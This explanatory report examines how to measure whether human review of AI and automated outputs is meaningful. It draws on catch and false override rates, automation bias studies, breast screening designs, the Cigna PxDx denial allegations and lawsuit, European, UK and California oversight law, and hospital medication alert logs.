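# Measuring whether human review of AI outputs is meaningful: review time, override rates and automation bias

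## What a human check of AI output is supposed to do

In human review of artificial intelligence (AI) output, a person approves, changes or rejects what the system produces before it takes effect. For example, radiologists check the marks that software places on scans, and officials sign off automated assessments of benefit claims. Some laws require human oversight, including the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system. Under this definition, a person monitors the output and steps in when it is faulty, and the oversight succeeds if it reduces harm.

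An "approved" entry in a log is weak evidence of meaningful review, because a person can approve a hundred cases without reading any of them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the decisions. If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the Supervisor regards the process as effectively automated.

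### Catch rate and false override rate

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a person approves or rejects each one. A careful reviewer reads them all and rejects 50, of which 16 are wrong and 34 are correct. A second reviewer approves everything. A third rejects one output in twenty at random, without reading any, and on average rejects one wrong output and 49 correct ones.

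| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 980) | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 | 34 | 80% | 3.5% | 5% | 96.2% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Rejects at random | 1 | 49 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 93.2% |

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes. The override rate covers both cases. It is the share of all outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes, and it is 5% for both the careful reviewer and the random one.

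A check provides information only if the catch rate exceeds the false override rate. Before review, 2% of the outputs are wrong. After the careful reviewer's check, 32% of the rejected outputs and only 0.4% of the approved ones are wrong. After the random reviewer's check, 2% of each group is wrong, so the reviewer's decisions don't help identify errors. A substantive check is one in which the reviewer rejects wrong outputs clearly more often than right ones. The difference must be clear because there are only 20 errors in a batch. The random reviewer will catch two or more of them by luck in about one batch out of four, and will then appear to have a catch rate of 10% or better.

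Reviewers of real scans fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review first readings of mammograms (breast X-rays), some by an AI system and some by other radiologists. Of 1,760 first readings, 446 were wrong, and the reviewers corrected 213 of those, a catch rate of 48%. They wrongly changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings, or 5%. The review was a substantive check, although it left more than half the errors uncorrected.

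### When a check is worth having

A check can be informative and still do more harm than good. It pays only if the errors caught outweigh the right outputs spoiled and the time spent. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* for the catch rate and *F* for the false override rate. If catching an error saves *V*, spoiling a right output costs *C* and each review costs *t*, the condition is:

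*p* × *H* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *F* × *C* + *t*

If the careful reviewer spends one minute on each output and a spoiled output takes five minutes to redo, the 1,000 reviews and the redone work take 1,170 minutes. The reviewer catches 16 errors, so the check saves time overall if catching each one saves more than about 73 minutes.

The balance between errors caught and right answers spoiled depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In the French mammogram experiment, a quarter of the first readings were wrong, and 394 of those 446 errors were false alarms about healthy breasts. Reviewers who caught errors and spoiled right answers at the same rates would catch about 10 errors in the 1,000 outputs above and spoil about 51 right answers. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does.

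Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a reviewer should spend checking each AI output. The time needed to find an error is random, with an average of κ minutes. Repairing an error takes *R* minutes, and missing one loses *c* minutes later. Checking saves time overall only when the AI's error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*). With κ at 5 minutes, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. At an error rate of 2%, the optimal checking time in the model is a little over four minutes per output, which would catch 58% of the errors. The model leaves out correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of checking.

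Psychologists study judgements of this kind with signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to tell errors from correct work separately from their readiness to report an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) recommend it for studying oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), whose employer is developing a commercial test of AI skills, give the arithmetic in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. The ability to tell errors from correct work is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The careful reviewer scores about 2.7 and the random one 0.

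How readily a reviewer should reject outputs depends on the odds that an output is right and on how much each kind of mistake matters. If 980 of every 1,000 outputs are right, the odds are 49 to 1. If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, the reviewer should reject only on evidence at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If accepting a wrong output is 49 times as bad, the reviewer should reject on any evidence that is more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one. A reviewer who rarely rejects could therefore be inattentive or could be using an appropriate threshold.

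For the same reason, a high catch rate is not enough. As Peh and colleagues put it, "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested AI systems as reviewers. A model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than a reviewer from another model family, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. Only the outside reviewer raised accuracy significantly. Its rejections also led to useful repairs more often, at one repair per 2.3 rejections compared with one per 6.6 for self-review.

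### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over contrary information or one's own judgement. It lowers the catch rate through omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person acts on the system's incorrect advice.

The idea comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied what happened when cockpit computers took over monitoring the instruments. In *Automation*, a report on five of their studies, Skitka argues that aids meant to reduce human error also create new kinds of error.

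Even experts can show automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which the cockpit display announced an engine fire that did not exist. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them still shut the engine down, though they later stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

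The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of the same bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis, and notes that its size varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The bias can be worse when a system has a good record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore be least alert when errors are rarest, which is a problem for anyone who relies on review as a last defence.

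### Ways for a person and an AI system to share a case

What a reviewer can add depends partly on when they see the AI's answer. Breast screening provides unusually well-documented examples because many European programmes already have two people read every mammogram, and researchers have tried AI at several points in that process.

The AI's advice can appear beside the case while the person works. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, calls this a concurrent overlay. The software marks suspicious areas and the radiologist decides. Radiologists in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, saw such marks, and according to Lund University the software also sorted scans into those for one reader and those for two. An overlay leaves no record of what the radiologist would have concluded alone. Some triage schemes in the review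 let software clear the lowest-risk scans with no human reading, so those scans have no human check to measure.

In another arrangement, the AI reads first and a person reviews its finished answer, as in part of the French experiment. Every override is then visible in the record, but the reviewer starts from the AI's conclusion and may never form an independent one.

The human can also judge first and then see the AI's output. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, describe a "safety net" of this kind in Germany. If a radiologist judges a scan unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert points to the suspicious region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. The same product also tags some scans "normal" before anyone opens them, so one radiologist can work with both arrangements.

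Recording a reviewer's judgement both without and with AI advice lets researchers count changes of mind. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and again at least two weeks later with AI advice. They counted a case as automation bias when wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement, and found a rate of about 7%. Some estimates would presumably have changed over that time without any advice, so the figure is only a rough measure of the AI's effect.

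Finally, AI can serve as one of two independent readers of the same scan. In ordinary double reading, the second person may or may not know what the first decided, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. An AI that replaces the second person need not have an equal vote. In one design examined in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, the AI's reading counts only when it agrees with the first human reader's, and every disagreement goes to another person.

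Arbitration is a further human decision on cases where readers disagree or, at some centres, on every proposed recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied one London centre of each type. Arbitrators at these centres overruled many of the AI's false alarms. They also overruled some of its correct recalls of women whose cancer was found only later, so arbitration has a false override rate as well as a catch rate.

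### Screening terms

Recall means calling a screened person back for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader clears. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after readers judged the scan clear. Interval cancers reveal misses that nobody could identify at the time of screening.

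Sensitivity depends on which cancers are counted. After arbitration in the study by Warren and colleagues, the readings that included AI had a sensitivity of 92.3% for cancers that the original screening had found. Sensitivity falls to 49.2% when interval cancers and cancers found at the next round, three years later, are also counted.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how accurately the final decisions identify who has the disease, whether the radiologist or the AI did the work, so neither is a catch rate. A radiologist who copies a very accurate AI system on every scan will match its sensitivity and specificity but catch none of its errors.

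### What accuracy on ordinary cases leaves out

Judging reviewers by how often they are right has the same problem. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the person who approves everything is right 98% of the time, while the careful reviewer is right 96.2% of the time. When the AI is usually right, a reviewer can score well by agreeing with it, so the score mostly measures the AI's accuracy.

Skitka reports an experiment in which this happened. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation with 100 events that required a response. Half of the students had an automated aid that prompted them. The aid gave no prompt on six events and a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their instruments never did. They did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, entirely because of the 88 events on which the aid worked. When it gave no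 prompt, they missed 2.44 of the six events on average, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. They followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

Asking reviewers whether they checked is not enough to show that they did. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared. The remaining evidence is reviewers' behaviour, which can be observed in three ways: review time, overrides and responses to wrong advice.

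Review time is the logged time between a case opening and the reviewer's decision. Imaging papers call it reading time, and papers on computer alerts call it dwell time. A time too short to read the case suggests an inadequate check, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer left the screen open. Careful reviewers may also have good reason to speed up, since the best checking time in Lijo's model falls as the AI improves. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since the careful reviewer and the random reviewer have the same 5% rate. Responses to wrong advice give the catch rate directly, but measuring it requires knowing which outputs were wrong, either by inserting errors deliberately or by waiting until the correct answers are known. Responses to correct advice must also be recorded, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get the best score.

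## Investigations and legal rules on token review

The best-known allegation of token review is based on review time. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors were signing off the output of a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

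### How PxDx works

PxDx is a matching rule, not a model that learned from data. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and, for each one, the diagnoses that justify it. When a clinic bills for a listed test or treatment, software compares the diagnosis code on the bill with the list. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes as a proposed denial to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to rule on claims. Cigna says in an undated statement that the list has about 50 procedures, all low-cost. One is the vitamin D test, which more than 200 diagnosis codes can justify.

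A person sees only the claims that Cigna's software would refuse. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that directors signed these denials electronically, in batches, without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

The reason was cost. An ordinary denial goes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars to process, about the price of the tests on the list. Before PxDx, Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and its officials estimated that this would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Individual review at the usual price would have used up the saving. A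 wrong denial costs the insurer little unless someone appeals, because the patient or the clinic is left with the bill.

Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. According to Cigna's statement, the system exists to speed up payment, and it pays 94% of the claims it handles automatically. It says PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims and come after treatment, so no patient goes without care. A clinic can also appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

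The statement also describes PxDx as simple sorting that involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. A fixed table of permitted code pairs is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though it is not machine learning. The review problem is the same either way, because a person signs a decision that software proposed.

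### What the 1.2 seconds show

ProPublica attributes the 1.2-second average to company documents, which a follow-up article in May 2023 described as internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. Cigna sent each medical director a monthly scorecard of PxDx cases. ProPublica did not publish the calculation, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the timing covered only the signing of batches or also the time between them. The figure is an average over batches, not a log of how long each case stayed open, and it doesn't match the former doctor's figure of 50 denials in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing summarising both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offers no other.

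The conclusion would hold even if that figure were far off. According to the company's spreadsheet, one director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if the director had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received only about 9.5 seconds. The doctors also could not have reviewed many claims carefully within that average. If they had spent five minutes on some claims and no time on the rest, 100 hours would have covered 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in a second or two, so the doctors did not review the files individually.

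Cigna argues that the directors did not need the files. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it describes them as checking the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. A director who knows the policy on vitamin D tests might be able to check a list of mismatched codes quite quickly. That would confirm that the software had applied the rule, which software seldom gets wrong. A mistake about a particular patient would usually show up only in the medical record, so spending more time on the same claim information would not have helped much. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

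The figure does not show whether the denials were wrong. Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many wrong denials the software proposed and how many of those the directors stopped, and neither number is public. According to the former doctors, the spreadsheet counts completed denials, so it doesn't give an override rate either.

ProPublica's report opens with the case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician who had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer judged it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The longer review inside Cigna did not correct the mistake, so individual review does not guarantee a correct decision.

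Time records can also be used to discourage careful review. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) covers Debby Day, a former medical director who handled a different stream of cases, those that nurses had marked for denial or were unsure about. Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on them. Day said that she checked guidelines, studies and medical records, and found files with the wrong name, body part or disease, including one in which a nurse had entered a newborn's mother as the patient. Day cleared fewer cases than many colleagues. She said that in late 2020 her bosses used the time records to push her to work faster or risk dismissal, without asking what errors her slower reviews had found.

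### What successful appeals can show

The 80% appeal success rate that critics of PxDx often cite comes from a different process. ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, used the figure in a letter demanding documents from Cigna. It describes requests for approval before treatment under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public insurance programme for older Americans. Patients appealed about one in five denials of these requests and won about 80% of the appeals, so about 16% of the denials were overturned. The 80% rate doesn't cover the four in five denials that nobody appealed.

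The gap is much wider for PxDx, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. If 5% of the 300,000 denials went to appeal and 80% of those appeals succeeded, 12,000 denials, or 4% of the total, would be known to be wrong. The true error rate could then be anywhere from 4%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to 99%, if every one was wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow that range, since people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have stronger cases, larger bills or, like van Terheyden, medical training.

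A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer erred. Some denials are reversed because the clinic later supplies a better code or a missing record, which the director had no chance to see. The complaint in *Veinbergs v. Cigna Corporation et al*, another suit over PxDx, gives an appeal rate of roughly 0.2%, but that figure comes from a study of insurance sold on the public marketplaces in 2021, so it may not hold for PxDx denials. Finding the error rate would require re-examining a random sample of denials, including those that nobody challenged. In its letter, the committee asked how many PxDx denials each director made and how often appeals reversed them. Those figures would help, but they wouldn't show how many unchallenged denials were wrong.

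### The lawsuit against Cigna

In July 2023 a group of patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. Their case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, depends on a promise in their insurance plans that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that PxDx only identified claims the company had a right to refuse, and that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx.

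The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the ruling in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd agreed with Cigna that the three plaintiffs had produced no evidence that PxDx handled their claims, but he rejected the argument that a doctor's signature made the decision a doctor's. He found that reading the plan to let an algorithm decide, so long as a medical director "pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language. He also considered a California statute under which only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds per request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

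At that stage a judge must treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the order is not a finding that the 1.2-second figure is correct. Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He allowed three plaintiffs to proceed with a claim that Cigna breached its duties as administrator of their plans, and two of them to proceed with a claim under California's unfair competition law. Both claims concern how Cigna reached its decisions, so a court could find that no doctor made them without deciding how many of the denials were wrong.

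By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned or were about to question most of the scheduled witnesses, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent all affected members as a class, and 15 March 2027 for the last brief on that request. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

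### Human involvement under the GDPR

Whether a person or a machine made the decision, the legal question in the Cigna case, also matters in European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. An organisation that adds a human reviewer can argue that Article 22 does not apply, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the reviewer's role.

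Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in joint guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data and do more than make a token gesture. When organisations assess the risks of the processing, they should also record how far a person is involved and at what stage. A reviewer who saw only a pair of mismatched codes would struggle to meet the data requirement, however long they looked. Neither the guidelines nor any of the laws discussed below set a minimum review time or override rate.

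The European Data Protection Supervisor's September 2025 paper sets a more demanding test, which is whether oversight improves the decisions. A reviewer with full authority and excellent training could still fail it by missing most errors. The paper also advises organisations to give reviewers enough time to assess each case properly, but it is guidance and creates no legal minimum.

In its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The agency could not avoid Article 22 merely because someone at the lender formally made the final choice.

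### The Uber drivers' case

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's claim of human review. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it argued that employees on a specialist risk team had examined the signals and made the decisions themselves. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, which meant the drivers had no claim under Article 22.

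The appeal court reversed that part of the ruling. It found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. The employees had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, and Uber had not adequately explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about the logic behind the automated decisions.

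The court decided the case on Uber's failure to demonstrate a real review, even though Uber held all the records of its own process. It did not rely on a log of review times. An organisation in the same position would need evidence of who the reviewers were, what they looked at and what they were free to decide. The judgment does not establish that the fraud findings were wrong, just as the 1.2-second figure does not establish that Cigna's denials were wrong.

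### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR's test applies to a decision about a particular person, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how companies design high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the Act.

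Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control those logs. The Act does not require them to calculate an override rate from the logs or to show that reviewers catch errors.

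The only numerical requirement in Article 14 is for the number of reviewers, not the time they spend. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work where the requirement would be disproportionate. Logs for these biometric systems must also record when each use starts and ends and who verified the results. These logs are the closest thing to a compulsory record of review time, although a system may run for much longer than anyone spends checking a match.

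The original Act would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Regulators therefore cannot yet enforce Article 14 for most high-risk systems.

### United Kingdom

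The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act sets no threshold for review time or override rates.

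The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take account of other relevant factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

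Both parts of that warning matter, because even the careful reviewer described earlier agreed with 95% of the outputs. The regulator considers it part of monitoring to record how often reviewers accept or reject outputs, and why. It also suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading cases that they should disagree with, which would measure their catch rate.

### California

California has separate rules for insurers and for automated decisions in general. The statute at issue in the Cigna case, section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, requires whoever makes the decision to be licensed and competent in the clinical issues involved. It does not mention review time, but time logs can still become evidence under it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California used the alleged 1.2 seconds as a reason to doubt that a doctor had decided anything.

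Senate Bill 1120, a later amendment that has applied since January 2025, bars AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a qualified professional may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. Because the wording covers any "software tool", an insurer would gain little by arguing that a matching rule is not AI. The requirement to consider the patient's history is easier to test than a general duty of care, since access logs can show whether the reviewer opened the record.

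California's privacy regulator has adopted wider rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. As in Europe, a business therefore avoids obligations by showing that its human review is meaningful. A log of approvals would not show that reviewers had analysed anything, and an override rate of zero would leave it unclear whether they had used their authority.

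## What logs of review time and override rates show

The longest record of review times and overrides comes from medication alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software compares the order with the patient's record and warns of problems such as an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Most of these systems apply fixed rules, and researchers studied nearly all of them before 2025. The results are therefore direct evidence of how people respond to repeated computer warnings, but only indirect evidence of how well people check current AI models.

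### How long doctors keep alerts open

In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015) calculated review times from three years of logs. The median across 25,965 drug-interaction alerts was 8 seconds, with a range of 1 to 4,913 seconds (nearly 82 minutes). Resident physicians, who are still in training, took longer than other prescribers. The ten most frequent of the 777 interactions produced a third of the alerts, and prescribers closed those alerts faster than ones that appeared only once.

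Times were shorter still at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) examined the 75 most common pop-up alerts there, which appeared 1.2 million times in 17 months. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under 3 seconds. They closed about a quarter of the inpatient alerts in under 2 seconds, and Elias and colleagues think many responses that fast were habitual.

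The Duke figures leave out drug-interaction alerts, which the system could not time accurately. Most of the alerts they cover were reminders about missing data or forgotten tasks. One was a seven-word request to offer sunglasses to a patient whose eyes were dilated. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, it takes less than two seconds to read. Another, about a patient with orders for both an epidural and a blood-thinning drug, has 26 words and would take more than six seconds, so three seconds is enough time to read only the first.

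Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on patient safety alerts, compared with 2.6 seconds on other kinds. They probably spent some of the extra time typing and clicking, because safety alerts more often required an answer. Inpatient alerts that needed a typed or menu response stayed open for a median of 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for those that needed only an acceptance. An organisation could therefore lengthen its logged review times by adding a compulsory form, even if nobody read more carefully.

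### What a timer misses

A timer doesn't record whether the user was looking at the screen. The prescriber who took 82 minutes over one alert had presumably gone to do something else. Elias and colleagues dropped all times over ten minutes for this reason, but a nine-minute absence would remain in their data. Such absences distort averages, since one 82-minute alert adds as much to the total as more than 600 alerts of 8 seconds each. Medians are less affected, but they don't show the very short times that matter most to an investigator.

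If a reviewer signs off a batch of 50 cases with one click, the log may contain a single time for the whole batch. An average like the disputed 1.2 seconds at Cigna cannot show which cases the reviewer opened.

Reviewers also read evidence while the timer is not running. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care physicians opened when they chose. After 208 of them (34%), the physician went straight to the patient's record. In those cases, they spent an average of 106 seconds on the alert and record combined during the first five minutes. When they did not go to the record, they kept the alert open for an average of 26 seconds. A timer that stopped when the alert closed would have missed any later work on the record.

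The same logs show that physicians opened the patient's record after 55% of the alerts that recommended a medication, though there were only 31 of these, and after 28% of the alerts that only gave information. Record access is more specific evidence of a check than review time is, because it shows which information the reviewer opened. Its absence is harder to interpret, since a physician who saw the patient an hour ago may not need to open the record.

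Finally, people learn to recognise an alert they have seen before. During the Duke study, some outpatient clinicians began receiving a new alert about patients with uncontrolled blood pressure, which required them to choose or type an explanation of what they planned to do. The median time was 10 seconds in the first two months and 6 seconds after that. The clinicians may have learned where to find the right option, or they may have stopped thinking about the patient's blood pressure. Elias and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no data linking the times to changes in care. Few studies have such data, but researchers working with a German breast screening programme could compare reading times with the cancers found.

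*An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives some support to the more favourable explanation. The researchers recruited 127 university students who had never used a prescribing system, told them the study was testing how easy the system was to use, and asked them to work fast. Each student entered 60 drug orders, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of them depending on the group. All students then entered the same 20 orders and saw the same 10 alerts, half of which pointed to real errors.

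| Alerts in the first phase | Median review time in the second phase | Correct responses in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of orders | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% of orders | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% of orders | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who were used to frequent alerts spent about a third less time on each one and did no worse. The time spent on an alert was also not associated with whether the response was correct. However, the task was simple, and everything the students needed was on the screen or on their task sheets. Even the fastest group spent more than 5.4 seconds on three-quarters of the alerts, so the experiment provides little evidence about alerts that people close in two seconds.

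### How often doctors override alerts

In these studies, the output under review is the alert. An alert is wrong if it is irrelevant to the patient, and the doctor overrides it by leaving the order unchanged. The catch rate is the share of irrelevant alerts that doctors override, and the false override rate is the share of relevant alerts that they override.

Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Researchers who examined the reasons for overrides judged about 60% of them appropriate. That share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts but only 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different medication because of the patient's kidney function. The hospital's overall override rate therefore combined warnings that prescribers were right to ignore with others that they should almost always have followed.

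Although 40% of overrides were judged inappropriate, the doctors' catch rate is still unknown because it also depends on the alerts they accepted. At the hospital's rates, out of every 100 alerts, doctors rightly overrode 44, wrongly overrode 29 and accepted 27. If all 27 accepted alerts were relevant, the doctors overrode every irrelevant alert and 52% of the relevant ones, which would be a substantive check. If all 27 were irrelevant, they overrode 62% of the irrelevant alerts and every relevant one, which is worse than choosing at random. The true rates are presumably somewhere in between, but finding them would require a review of accepted alerts as well as overrides.

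A hospital with a higher override rate can also have fewer bad overrides. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The two hospitals' results are not strictly comparable, since a pharmacist may let an override pass that a research panel would call inappropriate. Still, the override rates of 73% and 88% don't show which hospital had more overrides to worry about. A single rule, about prescribing two types of blood thinner together, produced half the alerts at the second hospital, so changing that rule could have changed the override rate considerably.

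Override rates also depend on what is counted as an override. Park and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, studied the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The alerts there were lines of text beside the order, and doctors could continue without responding. An earlier study by the group, based only on logs, had found an override rate of 61.9%. This time the researchers also read patients' records and found that doctors often removed an order after an alert, then entered the same order again. They counted this as an override if it happened within 48 hours.

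The team reviewed 382 alerts, 200 logged as overridden and 182 as not overridden. After reading the records, they counted 355 overrides, or 92.9%, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. The gap between 61.9% and 92.9% also reflects the second sample's focus on 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and the hospital's switch to a different alert database. But the overrides missing from the log show that counting clicks can understate the override rate. In an approval queue, the equivalent of a missed override would be a reviewer rejecting an output and later approving an identical one when a colleague resubmits it.

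Some hospital systems do not record whether anyone has viewed an alert and do not ask users to accept or override it, so no one can calculate an override rate from their logs.

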